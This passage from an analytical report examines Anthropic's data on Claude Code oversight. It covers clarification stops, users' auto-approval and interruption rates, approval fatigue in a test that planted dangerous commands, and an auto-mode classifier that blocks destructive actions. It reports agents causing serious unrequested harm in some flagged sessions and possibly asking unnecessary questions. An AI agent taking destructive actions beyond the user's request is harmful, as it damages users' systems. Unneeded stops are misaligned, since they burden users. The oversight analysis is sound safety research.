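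On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also did so more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. One would hope for a higher rate on harder tasks from an agent that asks when it is unsure, but Anthropic adds that the assistant may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Because it asks more on harder tasks, its overall rate may rise if users bring harder work as they come to trust it, even while it improves at every kind of task.

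Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for these stops. In 35% of cases the assistant stopped to have the user choose between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague request, and in 12% to get a password or other access. In these cases the user has something that the assistant can't work out from the code, like the director who receives a private circular each morning. A much better programming assistant would still have to ask such questions whenever a new task raised them. This suggests that much of the rate would level off, but Anthropic has not published how the reasons change over time.

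The table gives the study's other main comparisons. A turn is the stretch of work from when the assistant starts until it stops.

| Measure | Lower experience, earlier date or simpler task | Higher experience, later date or harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
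| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Actions with some human involvement, across Anthropic's wider business | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (most complex tasks) |

The first two rows seem to conflict. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also points out that interruptions would rise if experienced users set harder tasks. Its default settings push new users towards approving each action, so part of the change in the first row may come from people finding the setting that turns the prompts off. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the assistant more from the start than those who gave up after ten. Following the same users over time would separate growing trust from this selection effect.

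The agent in the third row looks most like one that needs less help as it gains experience. Over the same months, the assistant's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so the fall in interventions probably isn't due to people neglecting failures. But Anthropic was also improving the product throughout the period, and its staff were learning to use it. The figure counts interventions per session, so it doesn't show how often people stepped in for a given amount of work.

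The last row covers many different companies' systems. People were involved in a smaller share of the actions on complex tasks, although those tasks offer more chances for mistakes. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If so, the lower share reflects the burden of checking and isn't evidence that the agent needed less help. Anthropic also found that its method overstates human involvement, so both percentages are upper limits.

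The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic expected the typical turn to stay short because so many new and cautious users were arriving.

### Approving without looking

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the assistant proposed before starting work. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives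 an earlier approval rate of 93%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

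The earlier research on tiring experts relied mostly on simulated people, whereas these testers were real. The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect tiredness, or a habit that formed because every previous prompt had been harmless. Either way, each extra question made the answers to later questions less reliable. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. This makes their overall rate a poor estimate of how often users catch danger in their own work, but it is less of a problem for the decline within a session.

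Many users had already switched the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the assistant not to ask again about commands. These users saw far fewer prompts without the assistant having learned anything.

Anthropic responded by handing most of the checking to another program. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the assistant goes back to asking permission for each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test and did equally well early and late in a session. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved,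 but missed six that they had refused.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Permission prompts per session should therefore drop steeply from that date. Because the new default would cause it, the drop would not show whether the assistant needs less guidance.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But together with the controlled test, the comparison suggests that users who see fewer prompts need not be less safe, as long as something else checks the actions between prompts. Anthropic still advises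 users to review the assistant's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.
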